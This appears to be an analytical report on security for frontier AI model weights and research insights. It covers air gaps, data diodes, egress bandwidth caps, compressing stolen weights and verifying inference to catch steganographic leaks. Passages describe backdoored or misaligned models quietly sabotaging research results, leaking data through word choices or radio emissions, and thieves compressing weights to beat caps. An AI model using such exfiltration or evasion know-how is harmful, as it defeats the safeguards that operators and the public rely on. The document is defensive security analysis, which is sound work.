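The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private-sector version of the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews the candidate and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

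Restrictions on employees' personal lives also increase with the level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 staff must also give notice of their travel, and SenL-5 staff must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part whenever two people jointly authorise an operation on the weights.

One of the access rules looks unworkable as written. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. But people can use the SL5 network only from inside a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule means a researcher at SenL-3 or SenL-4 would need an escort all day. A company would be tempted to give most of its researchers SenL-5 clearance, which would defeat the purpose of having five levels. Thiergart and colleagues could fix this by setting separate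 rules for office areas and for the rooms that hold the weights.

For hardware suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues mostly apply existing NIST guidance. A company keeps a list of its suppliers, assesses them continuously and makes them pass its security requirements on to their own subcontractors. It buys from more than one source where it can. It examines critical parts before use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

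Before accepting a batch of accelerators, the company tests a sample of them, checking, for example, that they reject unsigned firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Such tests are good at catching missing or broken features but much worse at catching a backdoor, which stays hidden until something triggers it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They therefore want chipmakers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards, but the buyer has few ways to confirm that they have done so. A US defence programme called Trusted Foundry vets chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

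### Gaps in the draft

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including the limits of private vetting. A company can't search intelligence agencies' files, which are probably the best place to learn whether a foreign service has recruited a candidate. State laws may restrict how closely it can monitor its staff, and there is no agreed way to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legislation. Two-person rules help in the meantime, since a spy would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, but an OC5 attacker has years to place two people.

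Self-accreditation is a more serious problem for assurance. Government agencies accredit rooms built under ICD 705, but the draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager decide whether its facility meets the rules. That person works for an organisation that has spent a great deal on the building and wants to use it, so the arrangement lacks the independent evaluation that high assurance requires. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question. Accreditation by a government agency or an approved outside body would be a clear improvement.

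The draft also leaves some flexibility in what "SL5" means. A company applies different parts of ICD 705 depending on whether it is mainly worried about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, stolen research and models acting on their own. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the standard while protecting against different threats, so anyone relying on such a claim would need to know which threats it covers.

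Version 0.1 has no measures written specifically for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their operators' intentions. This gap matters less for theft than for sabotage. A network without outside connections blocks a model's route to the internet as well as a spy's. Shielded racks may also help, as Thiergart and colleagues mention that an advanced model might send messages by varying its machine's radio emissions.

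Sabotage is harder to prevent, partly because vetting doesn't work on a model. The draft also lets models write and run research experiments on the wider SL5 network, outside the weight enclaves, without full human review of the code. These experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, which may stop the code from attacking other machines but doesn't stop a model from quietly producing misleading results. This is an important gap for later versions to fill because automated research is the draft's main use case.

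### Levels for knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's earlier list, but six are specific to insights. These include eavesdropping inside and outside the building, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, and former employees. Each ISL adds measures to those that protect weights at the same level.

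The main additions tighten compartmentalisation step by step:

- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research informally on a need-to-know basis.
- At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and bans staff from using their own devices for AI research.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one can't read the files of another. Staff also have to report relationships and take compulsory holidays, since some wrongdoing comes to light only when the usual person is away.
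- At ISL5, nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments, each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels, and staff may have to live on site.

A company can keep weights off laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft, but researchers need insights on the machines they work with. A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect insights because they are so small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

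Compartments also hinder research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against states but very burdensome, and disagreed about whether the benefits justified the burden. The answer may depend on how long an insight stays valuable. If competitors are likely to discover a training trick within weeks, it makes little sense to house researchers on site to protect it. A method that would give a rival an advantage for years could justify much stronger measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this choice to each organisation, so an ISL indicates how much protection an insight has but not how much it needs.

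### What data-centre standards miss

Existing security standards offer limited help with AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares several widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that trains one company's most advanced models. It concludes that the standards work well for the systems they were written for but rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI training.

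AI training sends enormous amounts of data between accelerators inside the network, where a firewall at the edge cannot inspect it. This contradicts the assumption that the most important traffic crosses the edge. The connections between accelerators have no built-in points for inspecting traffic, and ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the volume. An attacker who gets inside may therefore be able to move around with little chance of detection.

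Checkpoints are another weak spot. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, which lets engineers resume training after a fault. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so engineers need to save checkpoints often. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't do enough to control access to checkpoints or protect them from alteration, and it recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

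Guo and Tomlinson's analysis is the initial draft of NIST Special Publication 800-239, which opened for public comment in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The threats it describes include attacks on baseboard management controllers, small separate computers on servers' circuit boards that let administrators restart and repair the servers remotely. These controllers work independently of the server's operating system and can change the server's firmware, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to plant code that survives wiping the disks and reinstalling everything. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a break-in on the management network can spread across a whole cluster.

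If one customer's data stays in an accelerator's memory after a job ends, the next customer may be able to read it. Researchers have also corrupted a model by repeatedly accessing a graphics processor's memory until the contents of neighbouring cells changed. Guo and Tomlinson classify AI agents as potential insiders because they act autonomously inside the data centre.

Guo and Tomlinson conclude that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data-centre security. Their draft starts to address the computing equipment, but leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate project. It also doesn't grade attackers or specify how much evidence a defence needs. Its recommendations, such as continuous monitoring and human approval for critical actions, are sensible but too general for an evaluator to check a particular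 data centre against them.

The SL5 draft covers much of what SP 800-239 leaves out. The Foundation for American Innovation had recommended this kind of overlay a month before the draft appeared. The draft deals directly with emissions, accelerator firmware and traffic between accelerators. It has no control written specifically for checkpoints or management controllers, although some of its general rules would apply to them. A company would have to combine all three documents to get a reasonably full list of what to protect, and it would still have no agreed way to show outsiders that it had protected everything on the list.

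### Whether any company can keep out a state

The argument that no company can keep out a determined state rests mainly on past breaches. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. States also have advantages that a company can't match. They can reuse tools they have already paid for, so each further attack costs them much less than the first. They may know techniques that no defender has heard of. And a company would find it extremely hard to resist its own government, which can send police or soldiers.

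This history is good evidence that heavy spending doesn't guarantee security, but it can't be used to estimate how often state attacks succeed, because successful defences are rarely reported and many successful attacks stay secret. Most of the organisations on RAND's list also had large networks with many users, whereas a company could keep a model's weights on a few isolated machines. Attackers can still breach isolated systems, as they did at Iran's enrichment plant, which had no internet connection.

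The best reply to the sceptics is that a system can meet SL5 without being state-proof, because RAND defines the level in terms of stopping "most" top-priority operations. That is a claim about probability, and it has to cover a stated length of time because the risk grows with the number of attempts. If each of *n* independent operations has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

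Suppose three states each make one attempt to steal a model while it is worth stealing. If a system stops 60% of such attempts, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the three succeeds. The chance falls to 14% if the system stops 95% of attempts, and to 3% if it stops 99%. All three systems stop "most" attempts, but few people would consider the first one secure. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Attackers learn from failures, which raises the risk, but attackers who rely on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one gets through.

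How long the weights need protecting depends on why they need it. Two years may be enough to protect a commercial lead, but not if the model could help someone build a weapon. RAND's figures also need regular review, because they define attackers by the number of people and amount of money involved, based on 2024 capabilities. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI is making attacks cheaper and letting less skilled people carry them out, so an operation that needed 100 experts in 2024 may soon need far fewer.

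This reply is convincing but limited, and it shows that current claims about SL5 are missing a lot. Neither RAND's definition nor the draft standard gives a probability, a time period or an expected number of attacks. A company that claims SL5 should supply all three. The company would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, because OC5 operations are too rare and secret for useful statistics, and no ordinary test team can imitate one. Evidence about particular mechanisms can be much firmer. For example, if a physical device limits how fast data can leave, an engineer can calculate the minimum time needed to steal the weights through it, however skilled the attacker is.

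## Isolated networks and one-way links

Isolating a system means restricting the paths by which information can pass between it and everything else. The simplest way to do this is to disconnect the computer. If no cable or radio link joins it to the internet, nobody can copy its files over the internet, however skilled they are. AI companies have often put convenience ahead of isolation. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, some researchers still kept model weights on their own computers, including laptops.

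### Kinds of separation

Under logical separation, two networks share cables, switches or computers, and software keeps their traffic apart. The software might run each network's systems in separate virtual machines, or encrypt each network's traffic with its own key. This is cheap, but a configuration mistake or a flaw in the shared software can join the two networks.

An air-gapped network shares no equipment with other networks, so data crosses only when someone carries it, usually on a disk. Attackers can still use that route. The malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant probably arrived on a USB drive, and Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks a company has to plan for. Daily routine can also weaken an air gap. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* describes air gaps as labour-intensive and prone to poor practice. Nexor has an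 interest in this view because it sells data diodes, but people who carry disks through locked doors every day probably start looking for short cuts.

A one-way link uses a data diode. In the common optical type, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a detector, so no signal can travel back along the fibre, whatever software an attacker controls. An examiner can confirm this design by opening the device. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, still advises using higher-assurance diodes on more highly classified networks, because a product may not work as its maker claims.

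A diode's drawback is that the receiver can't acknowledge the data it gets. Most internet traffic relies on acknowledgements, so ordinary connections have to stop at a server on each side, and the data crosses between the two servers in a simpler form. The sender can't tell whether a file arrived, so it usually sends the file several times or adds extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

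A filtered two-way link lets data pass in both directions through a cross-domain solution that checks it. Examples from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) include passing fixed-format messages between government and military systems and moving business files into or out of isolated systems. The messages are much easier to check than the files, because a business document has many places to hide something.

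Most real networks combine these arrangements. Checking what crosses the boundary at each point helps establish what "air-gapped" means in a particular case.

### The SL5 network

The outer network in the draft SL5 standard has no connections to external networks. Inside it, a company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. The network may cover several sites, including data centres in different regions and a research office in a city. Traffic between sites runs over lines that outsiders may be able to reach, so the separation there is logical and depends on encryption.

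This is why Thiergart and colleagues want two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, on every link between sites. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one encryptor. If the two products are independent, the chance of getting through both is one in a hundred. But Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers only as different manufacturers. Products from two manufacturers may contain the same chip or cryptographic library, in which case the chance could be much closer to one in ten.

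Traffic from a weight enclave has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is already encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hard to imagine between cities. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors could secure a long-distance link against a state. Encryption also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over a computer at the far end, so each extra office adds some risk.

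Weight enclaves sit inside the outer network. They hold the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run or fine-tune the models or to study their internal workings. Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own building or just a separate room or rack.

They call the enclaves air-gapped, but they also describe a managed interface that lets code in and gives the rest of the network access to the models. This is a filtered two-way link. A model is useless if nobody can query it, so the link isn't a flaw in itself, but the interface and its cap on outgoing data deserve most of an evaluator's attention.

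An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Someone must first test the code and sign it cryptographically, and the accelerators check the signature before running it. The signature proves who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but approved code may still be unsafe. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

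Anything too big for the capped link has to leave on encrypted physical media, which the cap doesn't cover. A courier may therefore be carrying a complete copy of the model, protected by an encryption key and by the people who handle the disk. Beyond its two-person rule, the draft asks only for "appropriate physical safeguards", which is too vague for an evaluator to test. It would be better to specify how the key travels, who may hold it and how the company confirms that it has destroyed old disks.

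Incoming data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors scan it for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) and other hostile content, in every format from text to video. Data that passes these checks moves to the internal systems, and anything suspicious goes into quarantine.

In their overview, Thiergart and colleagues describe human review as a step for all outside data, but their detailed controls require it only for quarantined data, and a company may review just a sample of that. A skilled attacker will try to write material that the detector passes, and these rules don't require anyone to review that material. Reviewing a random sample of the data that passes would help, though reviewers might also miss the poisoned data.

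### What isolation costs researchers

Researchers often study a model by typing a few lines of code, looking at the result and deciding what to type next. Thiergart and colleagues ban this kind of interactive coding in the enclaves. A researcher would have to write the experiment elsewhere, perhaps try it on a less sensitive model, submit it for testing and signing, and wait for the results to come back through the interface. If each round takes an hour, someone used to running a hundred small experiments a day could run about eight.

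Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, would probably suffer most. It needs direct access to the weights, produces a lot of intermediate data and depends heavily on following up unexpected results. It is also one of the few methods that might reveal a backdoor, so the rule makes backdoors harder to detect even as it makes another kind of attack harder. Companies could reduce the damage by approving a flexible set of analysis tools in advance, although the more a tool can do, the harder it is to show that nobody can misuse it.

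The outer network has looser rules on unreviewed code, but researchers still lose live access to the web, public code libraries and outside collaborators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting the most sensitive ideas from capable states could also require limits on remote work, travel and communication.

Training a large model across several sites may become impossible, because the sites normally have to keep exchanging updates that are far too big for the capped link. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces about two terabytes of updates per exchange. A courier could easily carry that much once a day, which averages only 23 megabytes a second, but the delay is a problem. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites normally combine their results after every step, a daily courier would leave each site working alone for 8,640 steps.

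Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning with one exchange between sites a day. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting a task many times and learning from the scores. This may tolerate delay better because each site can generate and score attempts on its own, but a company should test it before relying on it for a leading model. If it fails, the company would need one site large enough for the whole training run, which would also give saboteurs a single target.

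### RAND's secure inference data centre

Much of this cost comes from doing research inside the barrier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a secure inference data centre (SIDC) that would only run models that are already trained. It would combine strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols for communication between the partitions. Its designers would include only the features it needs, and would use formal methods on the components that most need high assurance.

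*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how engineers might arrive at such a design. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young don't mention the SIDC by name, but their slides from March 2026 describe very similar choices. They used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an owner can't accept rather than with a list of known attacks. They wrote down the steps a data centre has to perform, cut as many steps and features as they could, defined how each remaining controller must behave, and then repeated the process.

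Comer and Young ended up with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", and Anderson's findings about the GCOS III operating system support this view.

RAND claims that SIDCs can be built today with proven technology. SecurityWeek reported that in 2024 RAND thought it was not feasible to protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures could take five years. The two positions are compatible because an SIDC is easier to protect, with limited connectivity, software that doesn't change and few people allowed in. RAND accepts that these restrictions rule out most uses, and recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency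 response and pilot projects.

There is a good case for the claim. Evaluators have certified some data diodes at the highest Common Criteria level, and researchers have formally verified separation kernels. Defence and intelligence organisations have long used cross-domain technology, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in a blog post covered by Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. A centre that runs one finished model also doesn't need the compilers, notebooks and unfinished code found on a research network.

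But a system built from proven parts is not itself proven. RAND recommends that interested organisations now begin detailed design and prototyping, so the SIDC is still at an early stage of engineering. It would also need accelerators, which are large, complicated products that nobody has examined nearly as thoroughly as evaluators examine a data diode. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial accelerators fall short of what SL5 requires. Strict isolation makes this less serious, since a compromised chip with no route out can't send anything, but it could still corrupt answers or hide data in them.

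Supply chains are a further problem. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres, which suggests that the government doesn't yet have complete information about them. RAND's claim is reasonable if it means that engineers could start building an SIDC with existing parts, but there isn't yet good evidence that the finished building would keep out a determined state.

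### One request, in and out

Emergency response is a useful test because the person asking the question is usually somewhere else. Imagine a planner who wants a model in an isolated centre to work out which hospitals a flood will cut off. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, relays the principle that imports and exports should use separate paths, each one-way in hardware, and that the import path should include a protocol break. A protocol break means stripping off the original network packaging and passing on only the content. A design along these lines might work as follows:

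1. The planner types the question at an ordinary terminal, and a server outside the centre gives it a number.
2. An import server discards the network packets and rewrites the request in a simple format, with the number, the length and the text.
3. The request crosses the inbound diode, probably several times in case of errors.
4. A server inside checks the format and passes the question to the model.
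5. The model writes an answer, and an export server checks that its number matches an open request and that it isn't too long.
6. The answer crosses the outbound diode, and a server outside uses the number to return it to the planner.

Nothing can leave through the inbound diode or enter through the outbound one. GCSB points out that separate paths make it much harder for an attacker to launch an attack and get information out over the same path. This is valuable against an ordinary break-in, in which the intruder usually sends a command, looks at the result and sends another.

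An AI service, however, connects the two one-way paths by design, because it takes in messages from outside and sends back replies that depend on them. An attacker who can submit questions can therefore send instructions in and read the results, even when both diodes work correctly. If the attacker has also compromised the model or the software that runs it, an ordinary answer could carry a hidden message in its choice of words. A few dozen hidden bytes would be too few to steal the weights, but they could hold an encryption key or the gist of another user's question.

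Removing the return path altogether works only if the model is already on the user's side of the link. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal that receives data by broadcast, does all its AI computation on the device and can't send anything back to a network. The security argument comes from a company that has applied for a patent on the design, but the basic idea is sound if the aim is to protect the user's data. The design doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the weights secret, because every user would get a copy of them.

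An operator can make the return path safer without removing it. One option is to restrict answers to a list of hospital codes, which an export server can check completely. Another is to have a person read each answer. GCSB's *Diodes* also recommends monitoring how much data crosses, since a sudden change may indicate an attack, though a patient attacker would avoid sudden changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) warns that cross-domain security takes more than installing a diode. For a model that answers in free text, most of the remaining work is deciding what may come out.

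### Data that arrived before the gap closed

An air gap does not undo compromises that happened before it was set up. A company that switched to SL5 within six months, as the SL5 Task Force wants to make possible, would bring in models, code and training data from years of weaker security. If someone had stolen the weights during those years, isolating the original would not affect the stolen copy. If someone had poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, the model would still have it inside the isolated network.

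Isolation limits what that backdoor can do. An outsider can't easily send the trigger to a model on a network with no external connections, and stolen data has fewer ways out. But the trigger might be a date, a phrase that staff are likely to type, or a document that passes through staging. The backdoor might also do damage without sending data out, such as by adding a subtle error to research code. If the company uses its models to build their successors, the fault could then spread to those models.

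Thiergart and colleagues propose recording which version of the detector screened each item, so that the company can rescan old data when detection improves. This is sensible, but deleting a poisoned file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The company may have to retrain the model at great cost, and it would first have to be convinced that something was wrong.

The same gap exists in an SIDC. Its operator could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the running weights with that of the approved ones. A match would show that nobody had altered the model since approval, but not that the approved model was clean. RAND presents the SIDC as protection for trained models, so confidence in their training has to come from elsewhere.

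### Updating a fixed system

An evaluation of software stays valid until something changes, which is a reason to leave the software unchanged. But engineers keep discovering flaws, even in unusually careful work, as the seL4 crash of July 2026 showed. The operator then has to choose between running software with a known flaw and installing a change that might introduce another.

Nexor describes how a UK government agency imports patches through a data diode. The diode stops anyone from using the update path to take data out, which makes it safer than a two-way connection, but it doesn't stop a malicious patch from coming in. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* says that isolation controls how software enters a network but not what the software contains. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates for SolarWinds' network management software, and thousands of organisations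 installed them because they carried the company's genuine signature. A diode would have let those updates through.

An isolated operator can take longer to install patches. On the public internet, anyone can attack a known flaw within hours, but in an SIDC an attacker would have to reach the flaw through the narrow request format or get physically inside. It may therefore be safer to leave some flaws unpatched for a while, test each patch on a separate copy of the system and install a few well-examined changes a year. An urgent flaw in the import server would be an exception, because that machine has to read whatever outsiders send it.

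Replacing the model is harder. AI models become outdated quickly, so an SIDC that never accepted a new one would soon lose much of its value. If the architecture stayed the same, new weights could run on the same software, and the operator could reasonably call that software fixed. The system as a whole would still have changed a great deal, because the new model would behave differently. The evidence about diodes and partitions would still apply, but the operator would have to gather new evidence about the model's answers.

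The draft SL5 network must handle far more change because it is meant for research. New code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave. If models are writing most of that code, human reviewers will be under pressure to approve it faster than they can understand it.

### Judging the two designs

Some rules in both designs meet the first of the five requirements, a precise policy. For example, an evaluator can trace every cable and confirm that none leads outside. The SL5 draft's rule for incoming data is much weaker, because an evaluator can check that a detector ran but not that the data is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't set a figure for the cap on outgoing data. A precise policy is easier to write for the SIDC, because its software is fixed and designers can specify exactly which messages may pass between partitions. Neither design has an exact rule for what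 a free-text answer may contain.

The SIDC is clearly better at keeping the mechanism small. A diode is small enough to examine completely, and RAND wants the centre to include only what it needs. The SL5 network spreads enforcement across several sites, many encryptors and a large staff. Its enclave boundary could be small, but only if the company doesn't add exceptions for convenience.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires surprisingly little evidence of isolation. The NIST control on preventing data theft requires companies to test whether data can get out, but leaves the frequency blank. The draft doesn't specify one, so a company could test once every five years and still comply. RAND's plan to formally verify the protocols is much more ambitious, but a proof about a protocol covers the rules for exchanging messages, and someone still has to show that the software and circuits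 follow them.

Neither design has yet had the independent evaluation that high assurance requires. The SL5 draft lets a company accredit its own facilities. Peer reviewers could test the reasoning in RAND's report, but they couldn't check for installation faults in a facility that doesn't exist yet. If someone builds an SIDC, outside evaluators should find it easier to examine than a research network because there will be less to examine and it won't change during the evaluation.

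An SIDC could keep its configuration fixed for months, but a research network has to change more often, and re-evaluating all of it after every change would be unrealistic. The most promising approach for the SL5 design is to keep the enclave boundary fixed, have outsiders evaluate it thoroughly, and make its guarantees independent of the code and models running inside.

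## Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a protected system. It suits AI models because their weights fill terabytes, while a useful answer may fill a page. If a device on the only outgoing cable passes data slowly enough, answers still get through, but copying out the weights takes years. The device slows all data alike, so it doesn't matter how a thief got in or how well they disguise what they send. The cap can hold even after every defence inside the system has failed.

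### The arithmetic

The time a thief needs follows from a short formula:

time = size of the weights in bits × fraction the thief needs ÷ rate in bits per second

The fraction is less than one if the thief can compress the weights or do without some of them.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights. Sending all of them over a link capped at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days.

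How much text this amounts to depends on how much data each token can carry. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so each token can carry at most log₂(100,277), or about 16.6 bits. At 1,000 tokens a second, the weights would take about 15 years to leave. That rate is enough to send 5,000 words a day to each of roughly 13,000 people, if they spread their requests evenly. A large public service might send 50 million tokens a second, which could carry the same amount of data in under three hours.

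A cap on outgoing data can by itself protect the weights of a model that a company uses internally, or one that answers a limited number of outside questions. It can't protect the weights behind a popular public service, because any cap high enough to serve the customers would also let a thief send the weights out.

Even in good cases, a cap on outgoing data works only if the weights don't compress too well and the cap covers every route by which data can leave. Someone must also notice the theft in time, unless it would take longer than the model stays valuable. The cap achieves less if a rival can train a copy from the model's answers.

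### Caps at Anthropic and in the SL5 draft

Anthropic announced in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company hoped to lower the bandwidth limits over time until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't give the limits or say whether hardware or software enforces them.

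In the accompanying report, Anthropic called the control experimental and a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. Working on the control had already made staff find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect attacks. The protections were not meant to cover state operations aimed specifically at the company, so Anthropic was not claiming that its 2025 controls could stop the attackers that SL5 is about.

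Since then, Keri Warr of Anthropic has co-written several papers on getting more protection out of a cap, including *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They are evidence of what interests the company's researchers, but not of what the company has deployed.

Thiergart and colleagues go further in the SL5 draft and require hardware to enforce the cap on each weight enclave, so that it works even if nobody detects the theft. They acknowledge that this assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and require other controls where that isn't true. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. The model could also send out a short research plan for a weaker model to follow. These are sensible ideas, although every system that moves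 into the enclave gives an evaluator more to examine.

A company could also compress the answers and lower the cap to match. Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the text, which reduced it to about 3% of its original size. In a more extreme method, a small model outside the barrier uses ten yes-or-no replies from a large model inside to improve its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave. Depending on the test, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model had solved. Much of this improvement came from the extra thinking, not the ten bits. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model did better when it answered its own questions (10.8%) than when the large model answered them (6.9%).

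### How far weights compress

The fraction in the formula is hard to estimate because a thief can compress weights much more severely than a company would. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies need compressed models to run well straight away, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

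Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They compressed one with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%, but the retrained model was clearly worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, which MMLU doesn't measure.

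The results for the other model, which has 7 billion parameters, were much less alarming. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where random guessing scores about 25%. It received only a twentieth as much retraining, so more retraining might have helped. At 3 bits it scored 65.5%, no better than an existing compression method.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They base this only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. Their headline claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

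A careful defender should still plan for about one bit per parameter, because compression methods improve and the cap may have to last for years. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 93 days in the example become 13, and the 15 years become just over two. To keep the weights safe for five years, the company would need a cap of about 7,300 bits, or 440 tokens, per second.

Making the weights harder to compress has so far achieved little. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but a thief's copy had to be only 3% to 10% larger. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was running. It survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark might help an owner trace a stolen model, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

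### Checking answers by recomputing them

A public service can't lower its cap very far, but it can try to reduce how much hidden data each token could carry. The main threat is steganography, which means hiding data in something that looks innocent, such as the choice of words in an answer. A thief who controls the server could use the bits of the weights to choose between plausible words, and an accomplice among the customers could recover those bits from the answers.

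Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose catching this by repeating the calculation. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In principle, the same model, question and seed always give the same answer. The proposed system works like this:

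1. A gateway outside the model server logs each question, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model picks some of these at random and recalculates which token the software should have chosen at each point.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

Checking is cheaper than answering, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can check every position in one pass.

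This is difficult because honest servers don't reproduce their outputs exactly. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a tiny change can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions, and a thief can hide data in the choice of tokens there.

Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity, making the theft at least 200 times slower. They report the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that handles billions of tokens.

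The table shows how compression and checking would affect the trillion-parameter example. The compression figure comes from a model hundreds of times smaller, so the last two columns are rough estimates.

| Tokens leaving per second | Time at 8 bits per parameter | Compressed to 1.15 bits | Compressed, with answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 years | 2.2 years | 440 years |
| 60,000 (1 Mbit/s) | 93 days | 13 days | 7 years |
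| 50 million | 2.7 hours | 23 minutes | 3 days |

Checking helps a great deal, but the largest services can't rely on it alone. It also depends on demanding assumptions. The trusted server must be uncompromised, the logs must be accurate, the thief must be unable to predict which answers the server will check, and there must be no other way to get the weights out. The trusted server also holds another copy of the weights, which the company must protect.

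### Noticing the theft in time

A leak that looks harmless in one answer may become obvious over hundreds, but Rinberg and colleagues left the operator to decide how to combine the evidence. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest approach, an alarm that sounds at the first token the 2025 method rates as dangerous. It went off for nearly every honest series of answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because the method rated that thief's tokens only as suspicious.

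One detection method keeps a running score. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains more surprising mismatches than honest traffic normally produces, and falls otherwise. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long the method runs, provided the traffic and software stay the same as when the operator calibrated it.

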